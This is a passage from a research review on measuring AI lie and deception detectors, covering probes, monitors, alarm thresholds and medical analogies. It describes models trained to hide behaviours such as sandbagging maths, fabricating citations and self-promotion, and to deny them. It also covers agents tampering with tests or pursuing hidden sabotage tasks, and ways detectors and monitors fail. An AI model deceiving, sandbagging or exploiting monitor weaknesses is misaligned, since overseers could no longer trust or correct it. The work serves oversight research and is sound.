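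Cooney and colleagues therefore built new organisms from those two Qwen models, which write out their reasoning. For each hidden behaviour, they wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it. They collected the model's reasoning and answers on about 2,000 invented questions, mixed with ordinary trivia, and had another model make small corrections to these transcripts. They then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the transcripts.

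In four of the seven behaviours, the model fabricated citations about AI safety, steered users away from harming animals, promoted itself, or overpraised the work of Anthropic researchers. In two others it assumed the user's gender, and in the last it deliberately did badly at maths when the question was in English. One combination of behaviour and model was dropped because the model did not lie consistently, which left 13 organisms.

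To verify the models' beliefs, Cooney and colleagues discarded every run in which the written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But they had trained the models on that reasoning, so the models might only have been reproducing it. They therefore also gave the gender and maths organisms unfamiliar tasks that made the belief relevant without asking about it. In one, the user wanted a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, in which the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The "female" organism chose the feminine ending, although it denied knowing the user's gender when asked directly.

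On such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the intended belief 60% of the time with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. An earlier "male" organism did so 49% of the time. On 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming. For the other seven organisms, the evidence of belief is mainly their written reasoning.

Cooney and colleagues then compared four detectors:

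- A chain-of-thought judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reasoning and the answer but not the system prompt, and rated its confidence that the model had lied.
- The Apollo probe averaged its scores over the words of the answer. Its training examples were factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asked the model whether it had lied in its last message, and read the activations at the "yes" or "no".
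- The Unrelated Questions classifier asked 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and used the probabilities that the model gave to each answer.

The prompted lies were wrong answers to trivia questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. The results for the trained-in lies were very different. The table shows medians. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the TPR and the share of controls that the detector correctly does not flag, so random guessing scores 0.5.

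| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge still reached 0.82 on the trained-in lies. But Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that it had an advantage, because they kept only runs in which the belief was visible in the reasoning, which this judge reads.

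The Apollo probe still tended to give lies higher scores than honest answers, with an AUROC of 0.75. But its threshold, which the researchers had set to flag 1% of ordinary responses, no longer separated the two.

To find out why the detectors had declined, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender instructions as a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on these lies, so the fine-tuning had probably weakened it. The Apollo probe and the Unrelated Questions classifier were still near chance, which suggests they can't detect this kind of lie however it arises. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "there is at least a 95% chance that this model does not believe it has goal G", although they may be useful alongside other auditing tools.

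Their method has a circularity, which they acknowledge. Showing that a model holds a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection, so researchers can include only lies that someone can detect in some setting. A detector's TPR on those lies may overstate its TPR on lies that nobody can verify.

A disagreement over the maths organism shows how hard the question is to settle. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their own probe on seven of these organisms, and its AUROC was only 0.63 on the maths organism's denials. They argue that the probe was working properly and that the model did not necessarily believe, in that conversation, that it had the hidden goal. When they placed an example of the behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. Yet this organism had done best on the unfamiliar tasks.

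Both groups could be right, since a model might act on a tendency when solving a maths problem and be unaware of it when asked. Hollinsworth and colleagues also support their interpretation with evidence from another tool for interpreting activations. But if researchers question only the labels that conflict with their detector's output, the reference standard is no longer independent of the detector, which will look better than it is.

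### Labels based on outcomes

Developers can identify some dangerous behaviours without knowing what the model believed. They can find out whether an agent tampered with a test by comparing the test files before and after the run. An access log and a list of permissions will usually show whether the agent entered a system without permission. Reviewers may still disagree about what the rules allow, because an agent can have a good reason to correct a faulty test and a user's instructions can be vague. The developer can settle most of these disagreements by writing the rules down before the study begins.

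Smith and colleagues suspect that when models modify tests in order to pass them, the behaviour is mostly reflexive, so a detector that catches it may reveal little about strategic deception. They still consider it a useful target that is harder to fake, and think progress on it may be much easier.

The sabotage tests in *Telling FIBS* also avoid questions of belief. The researchers gave some agents a hidden side task and gave others only the main task, so they knew from the start which runs could contain sabotage. A language-model judge then marked the steps that served the side task. Every step from the first marked one onwards counted as a case, so a harmless step after that point is also a case, and a detector that doesn't flag it loses credit. The agents were following instructions, so catching them isn't direct evidence that a detector would catch an agent with a goal of its own.

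Outcome labels have two larger limits. They miss misbehaviour that leaves no trace, such as deliberate underperformance in a test, and they give little evidence of what the model will do next. Cooney and colleagues point out that a single dangerous act can be hard to tell from a mistake that is unlikely to recur, whereas evidence of a misaligned goal would be a stronger reason to expect further attempts. This matters a lot to an auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release, but less to a developer who wants a live monitor to stop the act. Monitors for test tampering and unauthorised access can therefore probably move on to the later phases without waiting for a way to verify the model's beliefs.

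Smith and colleagues also propose a way to evaluate a lie detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one of them has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is giving it useful information. But the detector might be tracking something correlated with lying rather than lying itself. In Werewolf, for instance, it could learn to recognise who is a werewolf, since werewolves have the most reason to lie.

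### The cost of label errors

Even a fairly accurate labeller can badly distort a study of a rare behaviour. Suppose 10,000 examples contain 100 true cases, and the labeller has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The labeller correctly marks 90 of the true cases and wrongly marks 99 of the 9,900 controls, so 189 examples are labelled as cases. A perfect detector flags the 100 true cases and nothing else. Measured against these labels, it catches only 90 of 189 cases, so its TPR appears to be 48%.

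More generally, if $\pi$ is the prevalence and the labeller has a TPR of $t$ and an FPR of $f$, a perfect detector will appear to have

$$\text{TPR} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

With the same labeller and a prevalence of 50%, a perfect detector has an apparent TPR of 99% but an apparent FPR of 9%, because the labeller has put 500 true cases among the 5,450 supposed controls. At a prevalence of 1%, a perfect detector would appear to catch at least 90% of cases only if the labeller's FPR were about 0.1% or lower.

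Label errors can also make a detector look better than it is. A detector that made exactly the same mistakes as the labeller would appear perfect, even though it missed 10% of true cases and raised 99 false alarms. This is a danger when one language model labels the transcripts and a similar one monitors them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in their training data are wrong, treating the judgement of another model, Claude Fable 5, as the truth. Half of their examples are cases, so errors at this rate do little harm. But if only 1% of examples were cases and the same error rate applied to both cases and controls, 10,000 examples would include about 73 controls mislabelled as cases, alongside 99 correctly labelled cases. A perfect detector would then appear to catch about 58% of the labelled cases.

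Other collections seem to have far more errors. Cooney and colleagues checked a set of questions from Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. In this set, a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question doesn't sound harmful. Their checking model disagreed with the official answer for 13% of the examples labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. Where the official answer is wrong, an answer labelled a lie may be correct. The checking model also makes mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much the errors in the official answers affect published results.

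Labels can also be wrong because the labelling rule is too narrow. In another MASK scenario, a visitor asks a church's AI assistant whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admitted that they did, but invented reassuring details about where the rodents were and who was dealing with them. MASK labelled the response honest because its rule covered only lies about whether the staff knew of rodents. Smith and colleagues found many ambiguous examples of this kind. They think the errors matter less for MASK's original purpose, comparing how often different models lie, than for testing whether a detector can identify individual lies.

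## Setting minimum accuracy before a study begins

A developer can measure a detector's TPR and FPR using labelled cases and controls. To decide whether the detector is good enough to use, the developer also needs a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR, and should write both down before seeing any results.

Medical researchers often don't set a minimum accuracy before a study begins. *Targeted test evaluation* (Korevaar, Gopalakrishna and colleagues, 2019) cites a review of 126 diagnostic accuracy studies, only 12% of which reported a statistical test of a hypothesis even loosely related to their aims. The paper warns that without such a hypothesis, researchers can easily present a mediocre test as a useful one. "Better than chance" is too weak a hypothesis, because researchers usually know the test is better than chance before the study starts. A target for the TPR alone is no use either, since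 anyone can reach it by lowering the threshold until the test flags enough cases.

Korevaar and colleagues describe a study that did set limits first. It evaluated rules for deciding, from symptoms, which children with a sore throat have a streptococcal infection and need antibiotics. About 35 in 100 have the infection, but at least 60 in 100 were getting antibiotics, and the researchers wanted to reduce that to 40. They set a minimum TPR of 85%, at which about 30 of the 40 prescriptions would go to infected children. That left 10 for the other 65 children, so the FPR could be at most about 15%. The researchers also required the whole confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) to fall within these limits. No rule passed. One rule's best estimates met both limits, but its confidence intervals extended beyond them. If the researchers hadn't set the requirements in advance,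 they could easily have reported that rule as a success.

Acceptable limits vary widely with the use. PRoBE's designers give an example in which doctors already biopsy every woman with a suspicious breast lesion, so the FPR of current practice is 100%. A marker with an FPR of 75% would be acceptable if it still flagged about 98% of invasive cancers, because it would spare a quarter of the women without cancer a biopsy. For screening the general public for ovarian cancer, they suggest an FPR of at most 2%, because false alarms would send huge numbers of healthy women for costly procedures. But they would accept a TPR of only 20% at least one year before diagnosis, since finding even that many cancers so early would be very valuable if doctors could then treat them successfully.

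### The net-benefit rule

Bossuyt, Feng and colleagues (2016), in *Early-Phase Studies of Biomarkers*, a group that included Pepe, described how to calculate such limits. Kerr (2021), in *Target Performance for Early Phase Biomarker Research*, sets out the derivation. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $B$ the benefit of flagging one case (compared with not flagging it), and $C$ the cost of flagging one control. On average, each example that the detector scores brings a benefit of $\pi \times \text{TPR} \times B$ and a cost of $(1-\pi) \times \text{FPR} \times C$. Using the detector is better than having none if

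$$\pi \times \text{TPR} \times B > (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR} \times C$$

Dividing both sides by $\pi \times \text{FPR} \times B$ gives

$$\frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{C}{B}$$

The left side is how many times more likely the detector is to flag a case than a control. On the right, $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is the number of controls for every case, and $C/B$ is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a true one. Few people could state $C/B$ directly, so Kerr suggests asking for the largest number of false alarms, $N$, that they would accept to catch one case. Then $C/B = 1/N$.

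In one of Kerr's examples, a marker is used to select women for extra mammograms between their routine ones. About 0.15% of women develop breast cancer in that interval, and a panel decides that extra mammograms for 250 women are worthwhile if they catch one cancer. The TPR must then be at least 2.66 times the FPR, so a marker with an FPR of 5% needs a TPR of only 13%. The requirement is much stricter if a positive result leads directly to surgery. For ovarian cancer, with 25 cases per 100,000 women and nine unnecessary operations accepted per cancer found, the TPR must be at least 444 times the FPR. Even a marker that caught every cancer would need an FPR below 0.23%.

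A second test before surgery lowers the accuracy required of the blood marker. Kerr assumes an ultrasound scan that flags 75.5% of cancers and 1.8% of healthy women. If the scan's errors are independent of the marker's, which Kerr calls a big assumption, the marker's TPR need only be 10.6 times its FPR. *Autoantibodies, antigen-autoantibody complexes and antigens complement CA125 for early detection* assumes a less effective scan that cuts false positives only tenfold, and aims for one cancer in every five operations. It arrives at an FPR of 2%, but only by assuming that the blood test catches most cancers. A marker at the limits suggested for PRoBE, a TPR of 20% and an FPR of 2%, has a ratio of 10 and would narrowly miss even Kerr's lower requirement of 10.6.

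A developer who sends a probe's alarms to a stronger reviewer can accept a higher false positive rate from the probe for the same reason. But a plausible-looking transcript might cause both the probe and the reviewer to err. Their errors would then not be independent, and the calculation would be too optimistic.

### Applying the rule to rare misbehaviour

Suppose one in 10,000 agent episodes (complete runs on a task) involves misbehaviour, and a detector has a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 1%. A million episodes contain 100 cases and 999,900 controls. The detector therefore raises 50 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about one alarm in 200 is true.

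The detector's TPR is 50 times its FPR, but whether that ratio is high enough to make it worth using depends on $N$. The last column below subtracts the false alarms from the 50 true ones, counting each false alarm as $1/N$ of a true one.

| False alarms worth accepting per case caught ($N$) | TPR/FPR must exceed | Net benefit per million episodes, in true alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | −950 |
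| 100 | 100 | −50 |
| 200 | 50 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | +40 |
| 10,000 | 1 | +49 |

If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, the team will spend about 33 hours reading for every real case it finds. That seems worthwhile for catching an agent that is copying out customer data, but not for catching one that read a file slightly outside its permissions.

The rule gives only a minimum, and a detector that barely exceeds it is hardly worth having. The rule also leaves out the fixed cost of running the detector and treats every false alarm as equally harmful. The ten-thousandth false alarm probably does more harm than the first, because repeated false alarms make reviewers less careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this "approval fatigue" among users of its coding agent, who stop paying close attention when the agent keeps asking them for permission.

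Many developers will also need to cap the number of alarms. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier work in which human reviewers could examine only 2% of an agent's runs. When misbehaviour is rare, almost all of the runs flagged for review will be false alarms, so capping alarms effectively caps the false positive rate (FPR). The developer can then require a minimum true positive rate (TPR) at that FPR. Some monitors can't meet a strict cap unless they flag nothing. For example, if a monitor gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10 and 2% of harmless runs score 10, any threshold that flags runs at all will produce an FPR of at least 2%.

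A good benchmark score can't replace this calculation. F1, a common score, combines the TPR with the share of alarms that are real. Benchmarks inflate that share because the target behaviour is far more common in them than in real use. F1 also ignores how harmful each kind of error is. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* gives a hypothetical example in which F1 ranked the test that missed the fewest cancers last, even though missing a cancer was assumed to be much worse than a false alarm.

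### Counting by turn or by episode

An FPR means little without a unit. Suppose the 1% in the example had been the rate for each turn, and an episode has 50 turns. If false alarms on different turns are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless episode is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.395$$

A million episodes would then contain about 395,000 with a false alarm instead of 10,000. This estimate assumes that false alarms are independent across turns. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that the rate per turn alone doesn't determine the rate per episode. Here the rate per episode could be as low as 1%, if every turn of the affected episodes had a false alarm, or as high as 50%, if no episode had more than one. To guarantee a rate of at most 1% per episode however the false alarms are distributed, the developer would need an FPR of 0.02% per turn.

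In practice, false alarms cluster within episodes. In Raghav's *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), one agent repeatedly pressed another to reveal a secret, and a probe scored each call to the second agent's model. The threshold was meant to flag 5% of harmless calls. Episodes in which the second agent never gave in had a median of 23 scored calls. If false alarms were independent, about 69% of these episodes would have had at least one, but 59% did. That rate is tolerable if a flag only sends one call for review, but not if it stops the agent. A threshold that stopped only about one in twenty of these episodes caught 21% of leaking calls, down from 82%.

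The prevalence and the TPR must use the same unit as the FPR. If episodes average 50 turns and one episode in 10,000 contains a single harmful turn, the prevalence per turn is one in 500,000. Developers should use the unit that an alarm interrupts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false-alarm risk as the probability that any step of a safe sequence triggers an alarm, which suits alarms that end the whole run.

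### Targets for different uses

The same detector could pass for one use and fail for another. The prevalences and values of $N$ in this table are invented, but they show how much the requirements can differ.

| Use | Unit | Prevalence | $N$ | TPR/FPR must exceed | Highest FPR if TPR is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking one action | Action | 1 in 500,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 1% |
| Stopping the agent | Episode | 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0.5% |
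| Sending the episode to a human reader | Episode | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 5% |
| Auditing a model before release | Model | 1 in 10 | 3 | 3 | 17% |

A detector can block an action only if it flags the action before it happens, so a high true positive rate after the event is irrelevant. A mistaken block can do little harm. When the classifier in Anthropic's coding agent blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer route or asks the user, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand. With a 1% false positive rate and 50 actions per episode, about 40% of harmless episodes would have at least one mistaken block. That might be acceptable under this arrangement, but not if a mistaken block ended the episode.

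When people read the alarms, the number they can read is likely to be a tighter limit than the net-benefit rule in the table. An FPR of 5% passes that rule but would produce about 50,000 alarms per million episodes. But the readers may not need to catch every case. If a model has a persistent fault that appears in 300 episodes, a detector with a TPR of only 1% has about a 95% chance of flagging at least one of them, provided its misses are independent. One confirmed example may be enough for the developer to find and fix the fault. A low TPR is much less acceptable if a single episode could do irreversible damage.

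In an audit before release, the auditors judge the model as a whole, and a false alarm might delay a product by weeks. If they score 1,000 transcripts and fail the model on any alarm, a 1% false positive rate per transcript would fail almost every model. They therefore need a rule for combining the scores into one verdict, and must set their accuracy target for that verdict.

The auditors also need to know how likely a model that passes the audit is to be dangerous. Suppose 10 models in 100 have a dangerous hidden goal. An audit with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5% clears about 90 models, 5 of which are dangerous. An audit with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% clears 82, only one of which is dangerous. The first audit has a slightly better ratio of TPR to FPR, but the second gives much stronger grounds for releasing a model that passes. Similarly, Korevaar and colleagues point out that a test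 for ruling out a disease can be useful with a TPR of 99.9% even if its FPR is 70%.

### When nobody knows the prevalence or the costs

Nobody knows how often models scheme, or how much it is worth to catch one, so any accuracy target relies on guesswork. Cancer researchers face a milder version of this problem. In *Design of Early Validation Trials of Biomarkers*, Normolle, Ruffin and Brenner (2007) accept that early studies often have little or no data to guide their design. They still want researchers to state their assumptions about prevalence and how serious errors would be, because doing so tempers enthusiasm for a new technology with realism about what it must achieve.

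A developer who doesn't state the assumptions still makes them. Anyone who deploys the detector from the earlier example, with a prevalence of one in 10,000, acts as if catching one case were worth at least 200 false alarms. To get such numbers from doctors, Day (2016) proposes a structured conversation in which they say how many patients they would be willing to treat for one to benefit. A calculation then converts their answers into a target TPR and FPR. A developer could ask its incident reviewers how many harmless transcripts they would read to find one real case.

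The developer can also use ranges instead of single values. When misbehaviour is rare, $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is almost exactly $1/\pi$, so the required ratio is about $1/(\pi N)$ and depends only on the product of prevalence and $N$. The example detector, with a ratio of 50, passes if that product is above 0.02. If $N$ is 1,000, it passes at any prevalence above one in 50,000, so people who disagree about whether the prevalence is one in 1,000 or one in 20,000 can still agree to use it. If $N$ is 100, the break-even prevalence is one in 5,000, which lies between their estimates, so they need better evidence before deciding.

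Some evidence on prevalence comes from OpenAI, which monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months, according to the trade news site SecurityBrief New Zealand. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation triggered the most serious level. That suggests a rate of detected misbehaviour below roughly one in 10,000. The true rate could be higher because the monitor may have missed cases. If it caught only a tenth of all cases, the upper figure would be one in 1,000. Later studies can narrow the range by sampling unflagged runs and timing how long reviewers take.

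Ranges help less when the possible harm is catastrophic. Someone who would accept a million false alarms to prevent one disaster needs a TPR-to-FPR ratio of only 0.01 at a prevalence of one in 10,000. Even a detector that flagged episodes at random would meet that minimum, which implies that the developer should examine every episode. Since that is impossible, the FPR has to depend on how many alarms reviewers can handle, and the minimum TPR becomes a judgement about how many missed cases are tolerable. A team that makes this judgement after seeing its detector's results will be tempted to choose a number the detector has already reached, so someone outside the team should probably set the minimum.

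## Finding candidate signals and testing them on known cases

Papers on AI detectors often combine phase 1, the search for a signal, with phase 2, the first measurements of true and false positive rates on known cases, because fitting a probe to stored activations takes little compute. A team can therefore try thousands of candidates, and some will look good for reasons unrelated to deception.

### How researchers make a probe

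Many deception probes follow a method that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published in 2025. Natarajan and colleagues built on this method and describe its steps.

The researchers start with a list of true statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They insert each statement as the model's answer under two system prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other says "deceptive" instead of "honest". Because the model doesn't write the answers itself, both members of a pair contain exactly the same answer.

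Next, the researchers run both versions through the model and record the activations at one layer for each token of the answer. They leave out the last five tokens. At "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet reached "largest" or "smallest", so a probe can't succeed just by recognising false statements.

They then fit a classifier, usually by *logistic regression*. Given the activations $x$ at a token, the probe estimates the probability that the prompt was the deceptive one:

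$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Fitting adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to minimize the average of $-\log(\text{probability given to the correct label})$. This average is 0.69 for a probe that always outputs 50% and approaches zero for a perfect one.

The researchers score a new response by averaging the probe's output over the response's tokens. They might set the threshold at the score that only 1% of ordinary, harmless responses exceed.

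The Apollo probe was trained only on simple facts, but it had an AUROC above 0.96 on tests for behaviours such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming. However, it sometimes gave high scores to completely honest responses.

One likely reason is that the labels record what the model was told to do, which can differ from what it did. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* trained probes on answers that Google's Gemma 3 models wrote after instructions to answer honestly or falsely. In 29–41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model may have answered correctly anyway. The probe for the largest model had an AUROC of 1.000 on the examples where the model answered falsely as instructed and 0.998 on those where it gave the right answer. The probe had learned to recognise the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it. That might be useful for detecting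 a malicious system prompt, but a scheming model would not have been given such an instruction.

### Picking the best of many probes

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on different combinations of prompt pair, layer, training facts and tokens, mostly to find out which of these choices in the recipe matter. On Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, the prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the training facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%. On the much larger Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair accounted for 71.0%.

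They therefore wrote new prompt pairs, including 16 aimed at particular kinds of deception such as bluffing, forgery and concealment, and tried the resulting probes on ten test sets. The probe from the original prompt pair had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The probe that did best on a small validation sample reached 0.721. Using the test results themselves to pick the best specialised probe for each set raised the mean to 0.797.

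Some of that last increase could be luck. Suppose a team tests many probes that are all worthless. Each has an expected AUROC of 0.5, but with $m$ cases and $n$ controls its measured AUROC will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}$$

With 50 cases and 50 controls, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard deviation of 0.058. The highest of 2,000 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 2,000 uninformative probes would show an AUROC of about $0.5 + 3.4 \times 0.058 \approx 0.70$.

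| Worthless probes tried | Average AUROC of the best, 50 cases and 50 controls | Average AUROC of the best, 500 cases and 500 controls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

This *selection optimism* also affects probes that work. If ten probes all had a true AUROC of 0.80 and their errors were independent, the best of them on 50 cases and 50 controls would appear to have an AUROC of about 0.87. Testing the winner again on examples that were not used to choose it removes this bias. On average, the worthless probe would then score 0.50 and the good one 0.80.

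Luck probably explains less of Natarajan and colleagues' result than the table might suggest, because their probes were neither worthless nor independent. To check, they split each test set in half at random and chose the best of the 16 specialised probes on one half. That probe also came first on the other half 45% of the time, against 6% by chance, so some probes do suit some test sets. But a developer would have to know in advance which probe to use, and the kind of deception a probe was designed for is only a rough guide. On artificial test sets for each of the 16 kinds, the probe designed for that kind was among the top three in only 8. For a developer who doesn't know what kind of deception to expect, the gain of 0.032 is more realistic than the gain of 0.108, which Natarajan and colleagues call a post-hoc result and treat as a ceiling.

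The original probe did worst on questions from MASK, where its AUROC was 0.374. This is below chance, so it tended to score honest answers higher than deceptive ones. In one example, the system prompt made the model a spokesperson for Boeing and told it to protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asked whether Boeing had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer, but a probe trained with prompts about outright lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may treat telling the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

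A probe can perform poorly even when the activations contain the information it needs. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe directly on examples from each test set, it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports a similar result for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. A probe trained on role-play scenarios had an AUROC of 0.606 when tested on deliberate underperformance. A probe trained on the underperformance data itself reached 0.869, even though it used only the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most.

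They then searched those 100 directions for a small subset on which a role-play probe would also work elsewhere. A subset of about 14 raised the AUROC on underperformance to roughly 0.83, but the search used labelled examples of underperformance, so Yoo and Skapars describe the result as an upper bound. In a more realistic method, a language model read examples from the role-play data and judged which directions were likely to generalise. This raised the AUROC on underperformance to only 0.662, but raised it from 0.706 to 0.881 on false reports about insider trading.

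### The ovarian cancer test of 2002

Testing the best candidate signal on new examples doesn't help if they have the same flaw as the old ones. Cancer researchers learned this from a blood test for ovarian cancer. A mass spectrometer can turn a blood sample into a profile with thousands of data points, as *Mass spectrometry-based proteomics techniques and their application in ovarian cancer research* explains, and software then picks out the points that best separate patients from healthy people. In 2002 a team reported in *The Lancet* that this method could diagnose ovarian cancer. According to *Advances in Proteomic Technologies and Its Contribution to the Field of Cancer*, the reported TPR was about 100% and the FPR about zero, even for early-stage disease, and the paper attracted wide media coverage and a few thousand citations.

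The programme behind the study put its raw data online and later added data from further studies. *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data* recounts that results on the later data were as good or better, and that other researchers used the data to publish ever cleaner separations. But two groups independently noticed that much of the pattern might come from the experimental procedure. *Serum diagnosis of diffuse large B-cell lymphomas* lists possible causes, including differences in sample collection, processing and storage, and instability in the spectrometer.

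An artefact can survive repeated testing. If a laboratory ran all its cancer samples in one week and all its healthy samples in the next, any drift in the machine would separate the two groups. Holding back half of the samples for a second test would confirm the result, and adding more samples would make it look more certain. To prevent this, the laboratory would have to process the two kinds of sample in random order, and preferably repeat the study elsewhere.

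AI researchers can make the same mistake if their deceptive examples come from one source and their honest examples from another. A probe might then learn to recognise the source, for example because one model writes longer answers. Contrasting system prompts can also create an artefact, since a model told to lie may write in a slightly different style. Researchers can look for such problems by changing something that shouldn't affect whether an answer is deceptive.

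### New styles and new kinds of lie

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* tested whether probes trained on plain answers to factual questions still detect deception when the style of the answers changes. It tested each probe on 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles. On plain answers, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for every model from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The average AUROC over the eight styles was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485, about chance, for the 27-billion-parameter model.

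The paper then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the new probe on the other four, where its mean AUROC for the largest model was 0.983. Most of the recovery from 0.485 seems to have come from reading the 34th layer instead of the 27th, because a probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the same four styles at the 34th layer. The varied training data added the last 0.06. The paper, however, attributes the earlier collapse entirely to narrow training data.

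Results on plain answers were little help in choosing a layer. So many layers did almost equally well that the 95% interval for the best one ran from the 9th to the 61st of 62. Natarajan's finding that the layer hardly matters may not apply here, since it comes from comparing only three layers in each model.

Changing the kind of deception caused even larger failures. The largest model's probe for factual lies had an AUROC of 0.147 on MASK, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Reversing its output would have helped for that model, but not for the 12-billion-parameter model, whose probe scored 0.753 on the same test. The probes were not just detecting how uncertain the model was about its next word, because removing the effect of that uncertainty reduced the AUROC by at most 0.004.

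*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from research programmes connected with Anthropic, tested whether training detectors on more natural lies would help. The models wrote the lies themselves. The researchers asked a model a question neutrally, then applied pressure and looked for a contradiction. In one of the 12 settings, the model had to solve a chess problem after a warning that playing too well would lead to its deletion. In another, earlier examples taught the model that a star marked the right answer. If it then chose a wrong answer with a star and gave a plausible explanation that didn't mention the star, the researchers counted the explanation as a lie.

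The dataset contains about 200,000 examples from eight families of models. The original labels were based on simple signs, such as whether the answer had changed. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with fuller information, about 25% of them changed, including 46% of those for one kind of flattery.

The detectors in this study were fine-tuned Gemma 3 models, not probes. The researchers trained them to answer the question "Did you lie?" about a transcript, using about 5,000 examples at a time from half of the lie types. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on those types but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the other half, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets did not help with new types.

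Training detectors on one setting where models denied an ability helped with the chess setting, where models also pretend to lack an ability, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that surface similarity predicted success better than their categories of lie did.

They offer three possible explanations. In the star setting, the model may have no access to the real cause of its answer, so asking "Did you lie?" would reveal nothing. The other two are the labelling problems that Smith and colleagues identified: some of the lies may be reflexes, and the pressure may have changed what the model believed. The first explanation fits another of their results, that models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves. But a model might also do worse on questions about itself because it tends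 to stay in role, so this result doesn't confirm the first explanation.

### Accuracy at a strict threshold

A detector that passes these tests still has to work at a low FPR. Zhang and colleagues trained their falsification probe on more realistic material than most, since they never asked the agent to lie. The pressure to lie came from things like a corrupted file or a notice from a manager. But the TPRs given earlier, 56.8% at an FPR of 2% and 18.9% at 1%, come from only 37 deceptive runs, so their 95% intervals are roughly 41–71% and 9–34%.

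Adding two more probes, for concealment and for evasive wording, made the results worse. The three together had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9% of deceptive runs at an FPR of 2%. Real examples of concealment and evasion were scarce, so the training data also included invented dialogues written by a Gemini model. A Gemini model also judged which runs were deceptive, and the test runs came from Gemini too. The probe may therefore do worse on agents from other developers.

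### Training on many more examples

Hollinsworth and colleagues obtained the most favourable results so far. They assembled Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, and trained probes on most of it.

About three-quarters of the transcripts are existing conversations with an extra question at the end, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The researchers included both "Yes" and "No" replies after both honest and deceptive answers, so the same reply is true in some transcripts and false in others, and the probe has to relate it to the earlier conversation. Other transcripts come from deception games, from models under pressure to lie, and from agents that misreport what a tool returned. The researchers balanced the honest and deceptive examples and controlled for transcript length. In the sources where a model had written its own lies, they added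 answers it had not written so that the probe couldn't use authorship as a clue.

They compared four probe designs, all of which read six layers. The simplest averages six linear probes and has about 25,000 adjustable numbers for Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model with openly available weights. The most elaborate, the *axial* probe, is a small neural network with about 7 million. It can combine information from different tokens and layers, so it could in principle detect that a claim at the end of a transcript conflicts with something earlier.

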